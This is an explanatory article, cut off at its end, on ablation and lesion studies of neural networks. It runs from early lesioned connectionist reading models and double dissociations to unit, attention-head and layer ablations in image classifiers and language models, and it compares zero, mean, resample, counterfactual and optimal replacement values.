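# Neuron ablation and lesion studies: measuring what individual units do in a neural network

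## What a lesion can show, and the first lesioned networks

In an ablation study, a researcher disables part of a trained neural network and measures how the network's performance changes, to find out what that part contributes. The part can be a single unit, a group of units or a whole layer. Researchers use the method on image classifiers, language models and small networks that model human psychology. The older word, lesion, comes from medicine and also covers cutting connections or adding noise to them.

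Lesion studies of neural networks borrow their reasoning from neuropsychologists, who infer what a brain region does from what people lose when an injury destroys it. Paul Broca's patients in the nineteenth century, with damage towards the rear of the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not produce it. Carl Wernicke's patients, with damage to the upper rear part of the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little. Medler (2005) gives the pair as the classic double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A and spares task B, while another does the reverse. Inferring function from injury depends on what Martha Farah named the "locality assumption" in 1994, which is that the mind consists of separable components, so that damage to one leaves the others working as before.

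Lesions are far easier to study in an artificial network than in a human patient, because the experimenter can choose the site and size of the damage, repeat it hundreds of times and then restore the network to its original state.

### Units, layers and the parts of a language model

The simple computing elements of a neural network are its units, or neurons. Each unit outputs one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function *f*:

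activation of unit *i* = *f*(bias of *i* + sum over *j* of weight from *j* to *i* × activation of *j*)

Geoffrey Hinton, who ran some of the early lesion experiments, describes the most common arrangement as three layers, with input units that represent the raw data, hidden units in the middle, and output units. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the right ones. In convolutional networks, the long-standing design for images, the unit in an ablation study is usually a whole feature map, a grid of neurons that apply the same weights at every position in the image.

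Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its results to this list. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name to a later pronoun. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, and the "neurons" of a language model are usually the units inside these layers. At the end, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

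### The ablation effect

The basic measurement is a subtraction:

ablation effect = performance without the component − performance with it

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% after an ablation, the effect is −20 percentage points. If the researcher measures loss instead, the effect of a harmful ablation is a positive number, because higher loss is worse.

A large effect is evidence that the network needs the component for the task, at least on the inputs in the test. Recordings can show whether a component is active during the task without damaging the network, but they don't show whether the network needs it. A unit may respond to every picture of a dog although no later layer uses its output, and removing it would then change nothing. Nick Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, extends the caution to brain scans, arguing that two tasks that produce different "hot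 spots" of activity may still use the same components, except for a few special ones or a difference in how heavily each task uses the shared ones.

A third property is whether a component is sufficient for the task, which ablating it does not test. To test sufficiency, a researcher would have to keep the component, disable the rest of the network and see whether performance survives. The input layer, for example, is necessary for everything a network does but sufficient for none of it. A component may also be sufficient for a task yet show no ablation effect, because another part can do the same job.

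### Lesioned reading networks

Much of the early work concerned deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain injury. Patients make semantic errors, such as reading "river" aloud as "ocean", and nearly all of them also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". Box-and-arrow diagrams of the reading system offered no good explanation for why the two kinds of error occur together, except that patients had injuries at several points.

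Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, trace this use of damaged networks to a 1986 experiment by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski. Hinton and Sejnowski trained a network to turn 20 three-letter words into patterns over 30 units representing features of meaning, through 20 intermediate units. The intact network was almost perfect. When they removed single intermediate units, 1.4% of the responses were wrong. Of these errors, 59% were the exact meaning of another word, and the substitutes resembled the right word in meaning or spelling more often than chance would predict. The low error rate fits a network that spreads each word over many units, so that no one unit matters much. The kind of error is also informative, and would not have been visible from an accuracy score alone.

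Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, built a larger model for comparison with patients. Its vocabulary was 40 words of three or four letters, eight in each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. The input units stood for letters in particular positions and fed 40 intermediate units. These fed 68 semantic units, the network's output, each of which stood for one feature such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units took input from the semantic units and sent output back to them. This loop let the network revise its output over several steps, moving a rough first pattern towards the nearest meaning it had learned. Each learned meaning is an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin.

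Hinton and Shallice damaged the trained network by removing a random subset of the units in a layer, removing random connections between two layers, or adding random noise to the weights. They varied the severity, made ten instances of each type of lesion and presented all 40 words each time.

A damaged network rarely produces the exact meaning of a word, so they set a rule for what counted as a response. They compared the 68 output numbers with the correct pattern for each word, using the cosine of the angle between the two (1 when the patterns point in the same direction). The output counted as a response only if its cosine with the best-matching word was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than with any other word. Otherwise, they counted it as an omission. They then sorted the errors by type. For the input "cat", the response "cot" is a visual error, "dog" a semantic one, "rat" both at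 once, and "mug" unrelated.

Damage almost anywhere produced visual, semantic and mixed errors at rates above chance. The exception was damage to the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units, which the network tolerated best. Lesions near the input gave relatively more visual errors and lesions near the output more semantic ones, but even damage wholly inside the clean-up loop caused visual errors, because it shifted the borders of the basins. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their first rough patterns of meaning are close together, and training has to shape the basins to pull them apart. When damage shifts the borders, the pattern for "cat" can end up in the basin of "cot". Visual errors were therefore not a reliable sign of damage to the visual stage in this network.

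How much damage a lesion appeared to do also depended on the measure. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections from the semantic units to the clean-up units, the network got 40% of the words right and gave no response to the rest. Yet most of the information had survived. In 91.7% of the omissions, the output was closer to the right category than to any other (20% by chance), and in 87.5% it was closer to the right word than to any other in that category (12.5% by chance).

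One lesion unexpectedly spared food words. After damage to the connections from the clean-up units back to the semantic units, the network still got 75% of food words right, against 34% for the next best category, a difference significant at the 0.01 level. In a patient, this would have looked like evidence for a separate store of knowledge about food. But no other lesion had this effect, and neither did the same lesion in a second network that Hinton and Shallice had trained on the same words from different initial random weights. The effect was an accident of one training run. A significance test within a single network cannot detect such accidents, but training several networks and lesioning them all can.

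The mix of errors was much more robust. Plaut and Shallice rebuilt the model with several other architectures and a different learning procedure, and found the same pattern as long as attractors still operated downstream of the lesion.

### Double dissociations and separate modules

If damage hurts task B more than task A, B may simply be the harder task. A double dissociation, in which a different lesion hurts A more than B, seems to rule this out, since B cannot be both harder and easier than A. Neuropsychologists have therefore long treated double dissociations as strong evidence that two tasks depend on separate modules. Results from lesioned networks cast doubt on that inference.

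The best-known counterexample concerns concrete and abstract words. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another, PW, read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced this contrast in a single network that pronounced words by way of their meanings. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones in this network, so they relied more on its clean-up loop. Cutting connections between the letter units and the hidden layer mainly damaged abstract words, and cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly damaged concrete ones. No part of the network was dedicated to either class. Plaut also found that the effects of individual lesions of equal size varied enough to cast doubt on conclusions from single patients.

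Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, studied how much the effects of random lesions vary. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form English plurals and past tenses, then lesioned one trained copy 1,065 times, each time removing a random 3% of the connections. Scores after damage formed a skewed bell curve. Some lesions in the tails spared regular verbs and hurt irregular nouns, and others did the opposite, although the severity, the network and the mechanism were the same throughout. They argued that because journals publish striking patient cases and pass over ordinary ones, some double dissociations in the literature may be the tails of such a curve. Part of the spread in their results comes from small numbers, since the intact network got only 20 irregular nouns right and each one lost lowered that score by five points.

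Two networks can show contrasting deficits even when only one of them is damaged. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained the same network design on past tenses under two handicaps. With 80% of the connections missing from the start, the network reached 75% on regular verbs and 22% on exceptions. With all connections present but the regular ending hidden in 60% of the training examples, it reached 38% on regular verbs and 97% on exceptions.

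John Bullinaria and Nick Chater had concluded the opposite in 1995, that a large enough network without modules shows only single dissociations. Bullinaria restates the argument in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*. Regular items support one another during training, so training pushes them further than irregular items from the point at which an output becomes wrong. Damage moves all items back towards that point, and irregular items cross it first wherever the lesion falls. Small networks break this rule because a single hidden unit may contribute more to an output than the total of all contributions, with the others partly cancelling it. Removing such a unit has wild effects because the unit is in effect a module of its own. Bullinaria found many such contributions in networks with 30 hidden units and very few with 100. Avoiding the artefact can take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden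 units as the task requires.

Bullinaria accepts Plaut's simulation and disputes only how it is described. The two lesion sites contribute to different degrees to the two classes of word, so opposite deficits should be expected, and whether to call the sites "modules" is a matter of terminology on which authors differ widely. He does concede an exception in a fully distributed network. When irregular items occurred about 30 times as often as regular ones in training, frequency and regularity had opposing effects, and certain amounts of damage to hidden units and to connections produced a full double dissociation. This requires careful balancing, though irregular words in real languages do tend to be the frequent ones.

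Chater later gave up the general inference. He points out that when one person is allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, nobody concludes that people digest the two in separate systems. Judging by these simulations, he is right. If removing X hurts one task and removing Y hurts another, and the result recurs across lesions and networks, then the tasks depend on X and Y to different degrees, but concluding that each task has its own dedicated machinery requires further evidence.

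### The form of the damage

Researchers have damaged networks by cutting connections, adding noise to weights, removing units, adding noise to activations and scaling all the weights down. For years most assumed that the choice of method made no difference, and early comparisons, including those by Plaut and Shallice, supported this assumption.

Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, tested the assumption on two influential models. The first was a model of knowledge about objects. Earlier researchers had reported that cutting its connections impaired naming in general, while adding noise to its weights impaired the naming of animals more than that of artefacts. They had linked the two forms of damage to two different brain diseases. Guest and colleagues trained 20 networks on each of two sets of 48 object descriptions. Networks trained on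 one set reproduced the reported pattern, but in those trained on the other, cutting connections made artefacts harder to name than animals, the reverse of the deficit attributed to noise. The two sets looked much alike, and the difference in results came from fairly subtle statistics, such as how many features the objects in each category had. In the second model, which carries out everyday sequences of actions, every form of damage except scaling the weights had equivalent effects.

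So the result sometimes depends on the kind of lesion, and nobody can tell in advance when it will. Anyone who reports a selective deficit after one kind of lesion should try at least one other.

### Lesions in language models

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) returned to the clinical approach on a much larger scale, lesioning five models of about one billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Aphasia is a loss of language through brain damage, and earlier studies had reported that lesioned models reproduce some of its recognised types. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights to zero in one of a layer's seven weight matrices (four in attention, three in the feed-forward part). Replacing the weights with their average gave similar results.

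The lesioned models produced 112,426 scored outputs in response to 20 prompts that called for describing a scene, understanding words and sentences, or repeating a phrase. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms. It also checked 6,000 texts from the research archive AphasiaBank, 5,000 from people with one of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

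Attention and feed-forward lesions did about equal harm, with at least one symptom appearing in 56.8% of outputs after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. The mix of symptoms differed more. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague content, stock phrases and drift from the prompt, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The differences were only one or two percentage points per symptom, but they appeared in all three model families and remained with a different scorer.

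Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Those affecting grammar and meaning came mostly from lesions in early layers, while those affecting fluency and word form peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through the network. Beyond about 70%, lesions had almost no effect. Studies that compare the internal states of language models with brain recordings, however, usually find the best match in middle to late layers. Roll and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the difference between what a layer contains and what the model depends on it for.

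The resemblance to patients was weak:

| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Lesioned models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding failure (anomia) | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Repetition loops | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

Symptoms also clustered in people in ways they did not in the models. In a subset of texts that speech-language specialists annotated, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the template of a classical syndrome, compared with none of the 255 model samples. Some lesions did resemble one type of aphasia more than another, which partly supports the earlier reports, but the lesioned models differed from people with aphasia much more than they resembled them. The loops are somewhat weaker evidence of the lesions' effects because the models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition.

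Model size is the more serious limit. In a seven-billion-parameter model, still small by 2026 standards, lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when Roll and colleagues lesioned several layers at once.

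## Removing units one by one and in groups: Morcos et al. (2018) and after

Setting a whole weight matrix to zero, as Roll and colleagues did, damages thousands of units at once. To find out what particular units contribute, researchers usually leave the weights alone and override the units' activations while the network runs. Such a study has five steps:

1. Choose the units. These can be all the units in a network, those in one layer, or a set that an earlier measurement picked out, such as the units that respond most strongly to pictures of dogs.
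2. Clamp them. On every input, the researcher replaces each chosen unit's activation with a fixed value, often zero.
3. Choose the measure and the data. Overall accuracy, accuracy on a single class and loss can lead to different verdicts on the same unit.
4. Repeat the ablation in several random orders. When units go one after another, the damage at each stage depends on which went first. Ablating several separately trained networks also guards against accidents of one training run, like the spared food words in Hinton and Shallice's model.
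5. Compare the damage with a control, such as the removal of equally many units picked at random.

### Fragile and robust networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, applied this procedure to three image classifiers. The first had two hidden layers and was trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The second was an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The third had 50 layers and was trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes.

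Morcos et al. (2018) wanted to know what distinguishes networks that generalise to new images from networks that memorise the training set. A network that memorises has to store something about each image separately, so it should use more of its capacity than one that has found a general rule. Removing a random unit should then be more likely to destroy something it needs.

Morcos et al. shuffled some or all of the labels in the training set, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in the image predicts such a label, so the network has to memorise it. They then clamped more and more units to zero and recorded the accuracy at each stage, a procedure called cumulative ablation. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on random labels can't do better than chance on new ones. Each accuracy curve therefore starts near 100% and ends at chance,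 and the useful measure is how soon it falls. They averaged the curves over ten random orders of ablation. They ablated units in every hidden layer of the digit network, but only feature maps in the last three layers of the two larger networks.

In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner, although the curves did not always track the share of shuffled labels exactly. Morcos et al. also added random noise to every unit at once in the two smaller networks and got the same result, so the fragility is not specific to removing units one at a time.

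Shuffled labels are an artificial case, so Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 data. The networks differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best withstood ablation better than the five that generalised worst.

To compare many networks, Morcos et al. reduced each ablation curve to the area under it, which is larger when accuracy falls later. Across another 192 CIFAR-10 models, covering 96 combinations of training settings, this area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy (1 would mean identical rankings). They then repeatedly drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area, without looking at test accuracy. The chosen setting was among the five with the highest test accuracy in 83% of trials, and on average its accuracy was one percentage point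 below the best. These correlations, from a simple data set, make the ablation curve a useful sign of poor generalisation, but they do not show that dependence on single units causes it.

Dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at each training step, made networks robust to ablation only up to the fraction used in training. Beyond that point, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a memorising network can survive dropout by storing a few copies of each piece of information, and that training does not favour more copies than dropout requires. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations by their average and spread over a batch of examples, made networks consistently more robust.

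### Selective units

By 2018, researchers had drawn attention to many units that respond mainly to one kind of input, such as "cat neurons". Morcos and colleagues measured this class selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes)

A unit with an average activation of 0.9 on pictures of cats and 0.1 on everything else scores (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. The index is low for a unit that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with mutual information, which captures this information, and got similar results.

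Removing more selective units did not reliably do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less harm. Almost all of this negative relationship came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post by Morcos and Barrett (2018) for their employer, the AI company DeepMind, concluded that neurons selective for cats are no more important than "confusing" neurons with no obvious preference.

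One objection is that comparing units from different layers hides a relationship between selectivity and importance. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, trained dozens of small networks on each of three image sets and removed units in order of selectivity. When they ranked all of a network's units together, selectivity was again a poor guide to importance. But when they ranked each layer separately, in networks with the ReLU activation function (which outputs zero for any negative input), removing the more selective units did more damage. They attribute the difference to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, so ranking the whole network partly sorts units by depth.

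Pooling cannot be the whole explanation, because Morcos and colleagues also analyzed each layer separately and found no positive relationship. The two studies also differ in how many units they removed at a time. Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively because single ablations miss information that several units share. Cumulative ablation often does more damage than the summed damage from ablating the same units one at a time.

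### Damage to individual classes

Removing a unit can also do serious damage to a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed single units from object and scene classifiers. One unit in a scene classifier responded to beds. Without it, accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 equally common classes, a loss of 23 points in one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 percentage points.

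Many units in that network's last convolutional layer behaved like the bed unit. Removing any one of the layer's units lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but for more than half of them it lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than ten points. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy than removing less selective ones, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but more damage to the worst-affected class.

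Because each class had only 200 test images, the largest of 365 drops in accuracy will be above zero by chance alone. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by rotating the layer's activations at random, setting one of the new coordinates to zero and rotating back, which removes a random mixture of units instead of a single one. Removing a random mixture did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single unit did. They also took the units whose removal hurt a given class most and removed them in groups. Removing five lowered the class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while random sets of the same size made almost no difference. This comparison is weaker evidence, because units selected for the damage their removal causes are bound to matter more than units picked at random.

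Morcos and colleagues were right that a unit's selectivity does not predict how much removing it affects overall accuracy, but many selective units matter a great deal for a few classes.

### Changing selectivity during training

A trained network may depend on its selective units without ever having needed to form them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argue that ablation cannot settle this, because it removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed with that unit in place. They controlled selectivity during training instead, by adding a term to the loss:

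loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity of the units

A negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Raising selectivity above its natural level lowered accuracy in every network tested. Reducing the selectivity of single units also reduced that of the most selective combination of units the researchers could construct, so the selectivity had not merely moved from single units to combinations.

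These networks can therefore perform well without high selectivity. This is compatible with what Zhou and colleagues found, because a network that has formed a bed unit may need it to recognise bedrooms even though a network trained without such units recognises them in some other way.

Selective units may still matter while a network is learning. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a 50-layer network as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity in the early and middle layers rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then dropped over the next few. Ablating the most selective feature maps did more damage in this early phase than later, although ablating random ones did even more damage. Selective maps mattered more than random ones only in the last group of layers, where this was true throughout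 training.

Ranadive and colleagues found that penalising selectivity from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate, but starting the penalty after five passes through the training data made no substantial difference. Leavitt and Morcos had penalised selectivity from the start in smaller networks and sometimes improved their accuracy. The size of the network or of the data set may explain the conflict, but neither study tested this.

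### Task-specific units in language models

Researchers who study language models now often find the units that matter for one task, ablate them together, and test the model on other tasks too. The other tasks act as a control, since general damage should also lower performance on them.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of matched pairs of prompts with different correct answers. For example, the correct next word is "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table".

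Ablating every neuron separately would have taken too long, so they estimated the effects with a method called attribution patching:

estimated effect = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the prompts and its response affects the answer. For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then ran the model on a different task, setting these neurons to the values they take on that task's alternative prompt.

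Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 when they came from different ones:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. This design is stronger than a comparison with random neurons, because removing each set seriously impairs performance in at least one domain. The results amount to a double dissociation between most pairs of domains, repeated across six models.

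The result gives less support to the "modular architecture" of the title. Two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9% of their top neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Some tasks within a domain are near-duplicates, such as the same kind of addition written in digits and in words, which raises the within-domain average. The size of the performance drop also depends on the replacement value. In one of the models, replacing the activations of formal-reasoning neurons with values from the alternative prompt, which push the model towards the wrong answer, lowered performance on other tasks in that domain by 32.9 points. Replacing them with zeros lowered it by 6.2 points. The contrast between domains remained with both methods.

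Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for important attention heads instead of neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Finding the five most important one at a time, by testing the removal of each head, leaving out the one whose removal lowers accuracy most and repeating the search, would take 5,120 evaluations of the model. Bair and colleagues used 100 evaluations, each time setting a different random 2% of the heads to zero and measuring accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. They then fitted a regression that predicts accuracy from which heads are missing and gives most heads a weight of zero. They selected the five heads with the most negative weights for ablation. This method assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up.

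Removing these five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 40.6 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by 1.0. Removing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of 5.8. This was a larger drop than on any of the seven other benchmarks, which suggests that GSM8K is a fragile test, perhaps because one mistake in a long solution can make the answer wrong. A separate test of plain arithmetic is better evidence, because accuracy fell by 60.2 points without the chosen heads and not at all without random ones.

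The loss on general benchmarks is small partly because Bair and colleagues set aside the "universal" heads that their search also found. Removing just one of these, in the second layer, lowered scores by about 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on the general benchmarks. The mathematics heads are also not enough on their own, since the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept only the task-specific heads and removed most of the others.

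### Matching the size of the disturbance

Zeroing five random heads may change the residual stream by a different amount than zeroing the chosen five. If the chosen heads have larger outputs, part of the damage may come from the size of the change, and any other change of that size at the same point might do as much harm.

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, designed a control for this. MambaVision is an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated a block by replacing its output with the average output over 256 images. This is the same as adding a disturbance, the average minus the actual output, to the residual stream. For the control, they added the same numbers in shuffled order. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters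 at the same place, but no longer corresponds to anything the block computed. The difference in damage is the part that depends on the block's content:

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

In the smallest version of the model, one attention block seemed the most important of the 12 tested. Removing it lowered accuracy on 50,000 images by 1.13 percentage points, more than removing any other block. But shuffled disturbances of the same size lowered accuracy by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect (the difference between removal and the shuffled disturbance) was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The ranking of blocks by ablation damage mostly reflected how sensitive the network is at each position and how large the disturbance was.

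The shuffled control can detect when a block's content matters. In two classifiers built only from attention blocks, real ablations did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than shuffled ones. Removing a single block from those models also did five to six times as much damage on average, so the content effect could be larger. Relative to the damage, the content effects in the smallest MambaVision were about as large as in one of the two classifiers. The content of its blocks had a clear effect when Kousar and Zia removed all six attention blocks together. Accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances, even when they used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage so that the disturbances still reinforced one another.

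A size-matched control needs several shuffles. In the largest MambaVision, three blocks appeared to have a content effect with one shuffle but not with ten. Shuffling can also be harsher than the real ablation, because it may put large values where the network normally has small ones. In the first layer of one of the attention-only models, the shuffled disturbance caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second control, which keeps every number in its place and flips the signs of a random half. In MambaVision, it led to the same conclusion.

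## Choosing the value that replaces a unit: zero, mean, resample and others

Every ablation replaces a unit's activation with some value, and the choice of value can greatly change how important the unit seems, as Han and colleagues found with formal-reasoning neurons.

### Five replacement values

Write *a*(*x*) for a unit's activation on the input *x*. The five main methods replace it as follows:

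| Method | Replacement value | Data needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | How does the network perform when the unit outputs nothing? |
| Mean | Average of *a*(*x′*) over a reference set | Reference inputs | How does it perform when the unit's output is always average? |
| Resample | *a*(*x′*), with *x′* drawn at random from the reference set | Reference inputs | How does it perform when the unit responds to some other input? |
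| Counterfactual | *a*(*x\**), where *x\** differs from *x* only in the feature under study | A matched partner for every input | Does the network use this unit's information about that feature? |
| Optimal | The constant *c* with the lowest average loss | Reference inputs and a search for *c* | How well can the network do with no information from this unit? |

Counterfactual ablation is the most specific of the five. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model should complete with "Rome". The replacement activations come from "The Louvre is in", which changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question. A component that only detects English has much the same activation on both prompts, so replacing its activation has little effect. A researcher looking for such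 components would instead take the activations from an Italian version of the sentence.

The drawback is that researchers have to devise the matched inputs for each task. For broad abilities, such as predicting ordinary text, there may be no sensible match.

### A worked example

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two equally common classes, A and B, using a single unit. The unit's activation *a* is 5 on every A and 3 on every B. The margin, which is the logit for A minus the logit for B, is 2(*a* − 4). The intact network's margin is +2 on A and −2 on B, so it is always right and gives the right class a probability of 88%. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.127.

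| Replacement | Margin on A | Margin on B | Accuracy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +2 | −2 | 100% | 0.127 |
| Zero | −8 | −8 | 50% | 4.00 |
| Mean (4) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| Resample (5 or 3) | +2 or −2 | +2 or −2 | 50% | 1.127 |
| Counterfactual (3 on A, 5 on B) | −2 | +2 | 0% | 2.127 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation all remove the same information, because none of their replacement values depends on the class. Accuracy is at chance under all three (counting a tie as a coin toss), but the losses are very different. Under zero ablation, the network assigns almost all the probability to B for every input, so its loss is 8 on every A. Under mean ablation, it gives each class a probability of 50%. No constant gives a lower average loss here, so the mean is also the optimal constant, though this is not true in general.

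Zero has no special status in this network. If the unit's activation were 1 on A and −1 on B, and the margin were 2*a, the network would give the same outputs, but zero ablation would produce a loss of 0.693 instead of 4.00.

The comparison also depends on the measure. The average margin in favour of the right class falls from 2 to 0 under all three methods: zero, mean and resample ablation. Under zero ablation, it falls to 0 because the margins of 8 in the wrong direction cancel those in the right direction. Loss differs between the three methods because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

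### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can harm performance. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input, and spoofing inserts false information. The false information may make the network treat the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with information from other units and put later layers into states that never arose in training.

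In the worked example, replacing the unit's activation with the optimal constant raises the loss by 0.57, which is the effect of deletion alone. Zero ablation raises the loss by 3.87, so about 3.3 of that is spoofing, because an activation of 0 looks like an extreme case of class B. Resample ablation raises it by 1.00, of which 0.43 is spoofing.

Li and Janson prove that no replacement that ignores the input can have a smaller loss gap (the rise in loss from the ablation) than the optimal constant. Let *g*(*c*) be the average loss with the activation fixed at *c*. Zero ablation has the loss *g*(0), and mean ablation has the loss *g*(mean). Resample ablation uses many different constants, but it draws them independently of the input, so its loss is an average of *g*(*c*) over those constants. An average cannot be lower than the smallest value it could include:

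loss under resample ablation = average of *g*(*c*) ≥ minimum of *g*(*c*) = loss under optimal ablation

The proof does not cover counterfactual ablation, whose replacement value changes with the input and may still carry useful information about it. For the other methods, any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, since the optimal constant also carries no information about the input. The loss increase under optimal ablation may also include some spoofing if no possible value of the unit has a neutral effect on later layers.

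The size of the difference depends on the network. Li and Janson measured it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks one at a time and measured loss against the intact model's own predictions. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero gap, 33.0% of the mean gap and 17.7% of the resample gap. Most of the importance that the three older methods assigned to a typical component was therefore due to spoofing.

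The methods also gave different rankings of the components. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, for which they replaced the names in each prompt with other names chosen at random. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and only 0.590 for zero ablation. This favours optimal ablation only if counterfactual ablation is a good benchmark. Li and Janson think counterfactual ablation may be the best of the earlier methods at isolating deletion, because the prompt with replaced names keeps most of the original context.

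Optimal ablation takes more work than the other methods. There is no formula for the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. Fitting constants for many components at once also amounts to retraining some of the network's biases, so part of a good score may come from adapting the network to the task. Testing on held-out inputs guards against overfitting but doesn't rule out this adaptation.

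### When the choice changes the result

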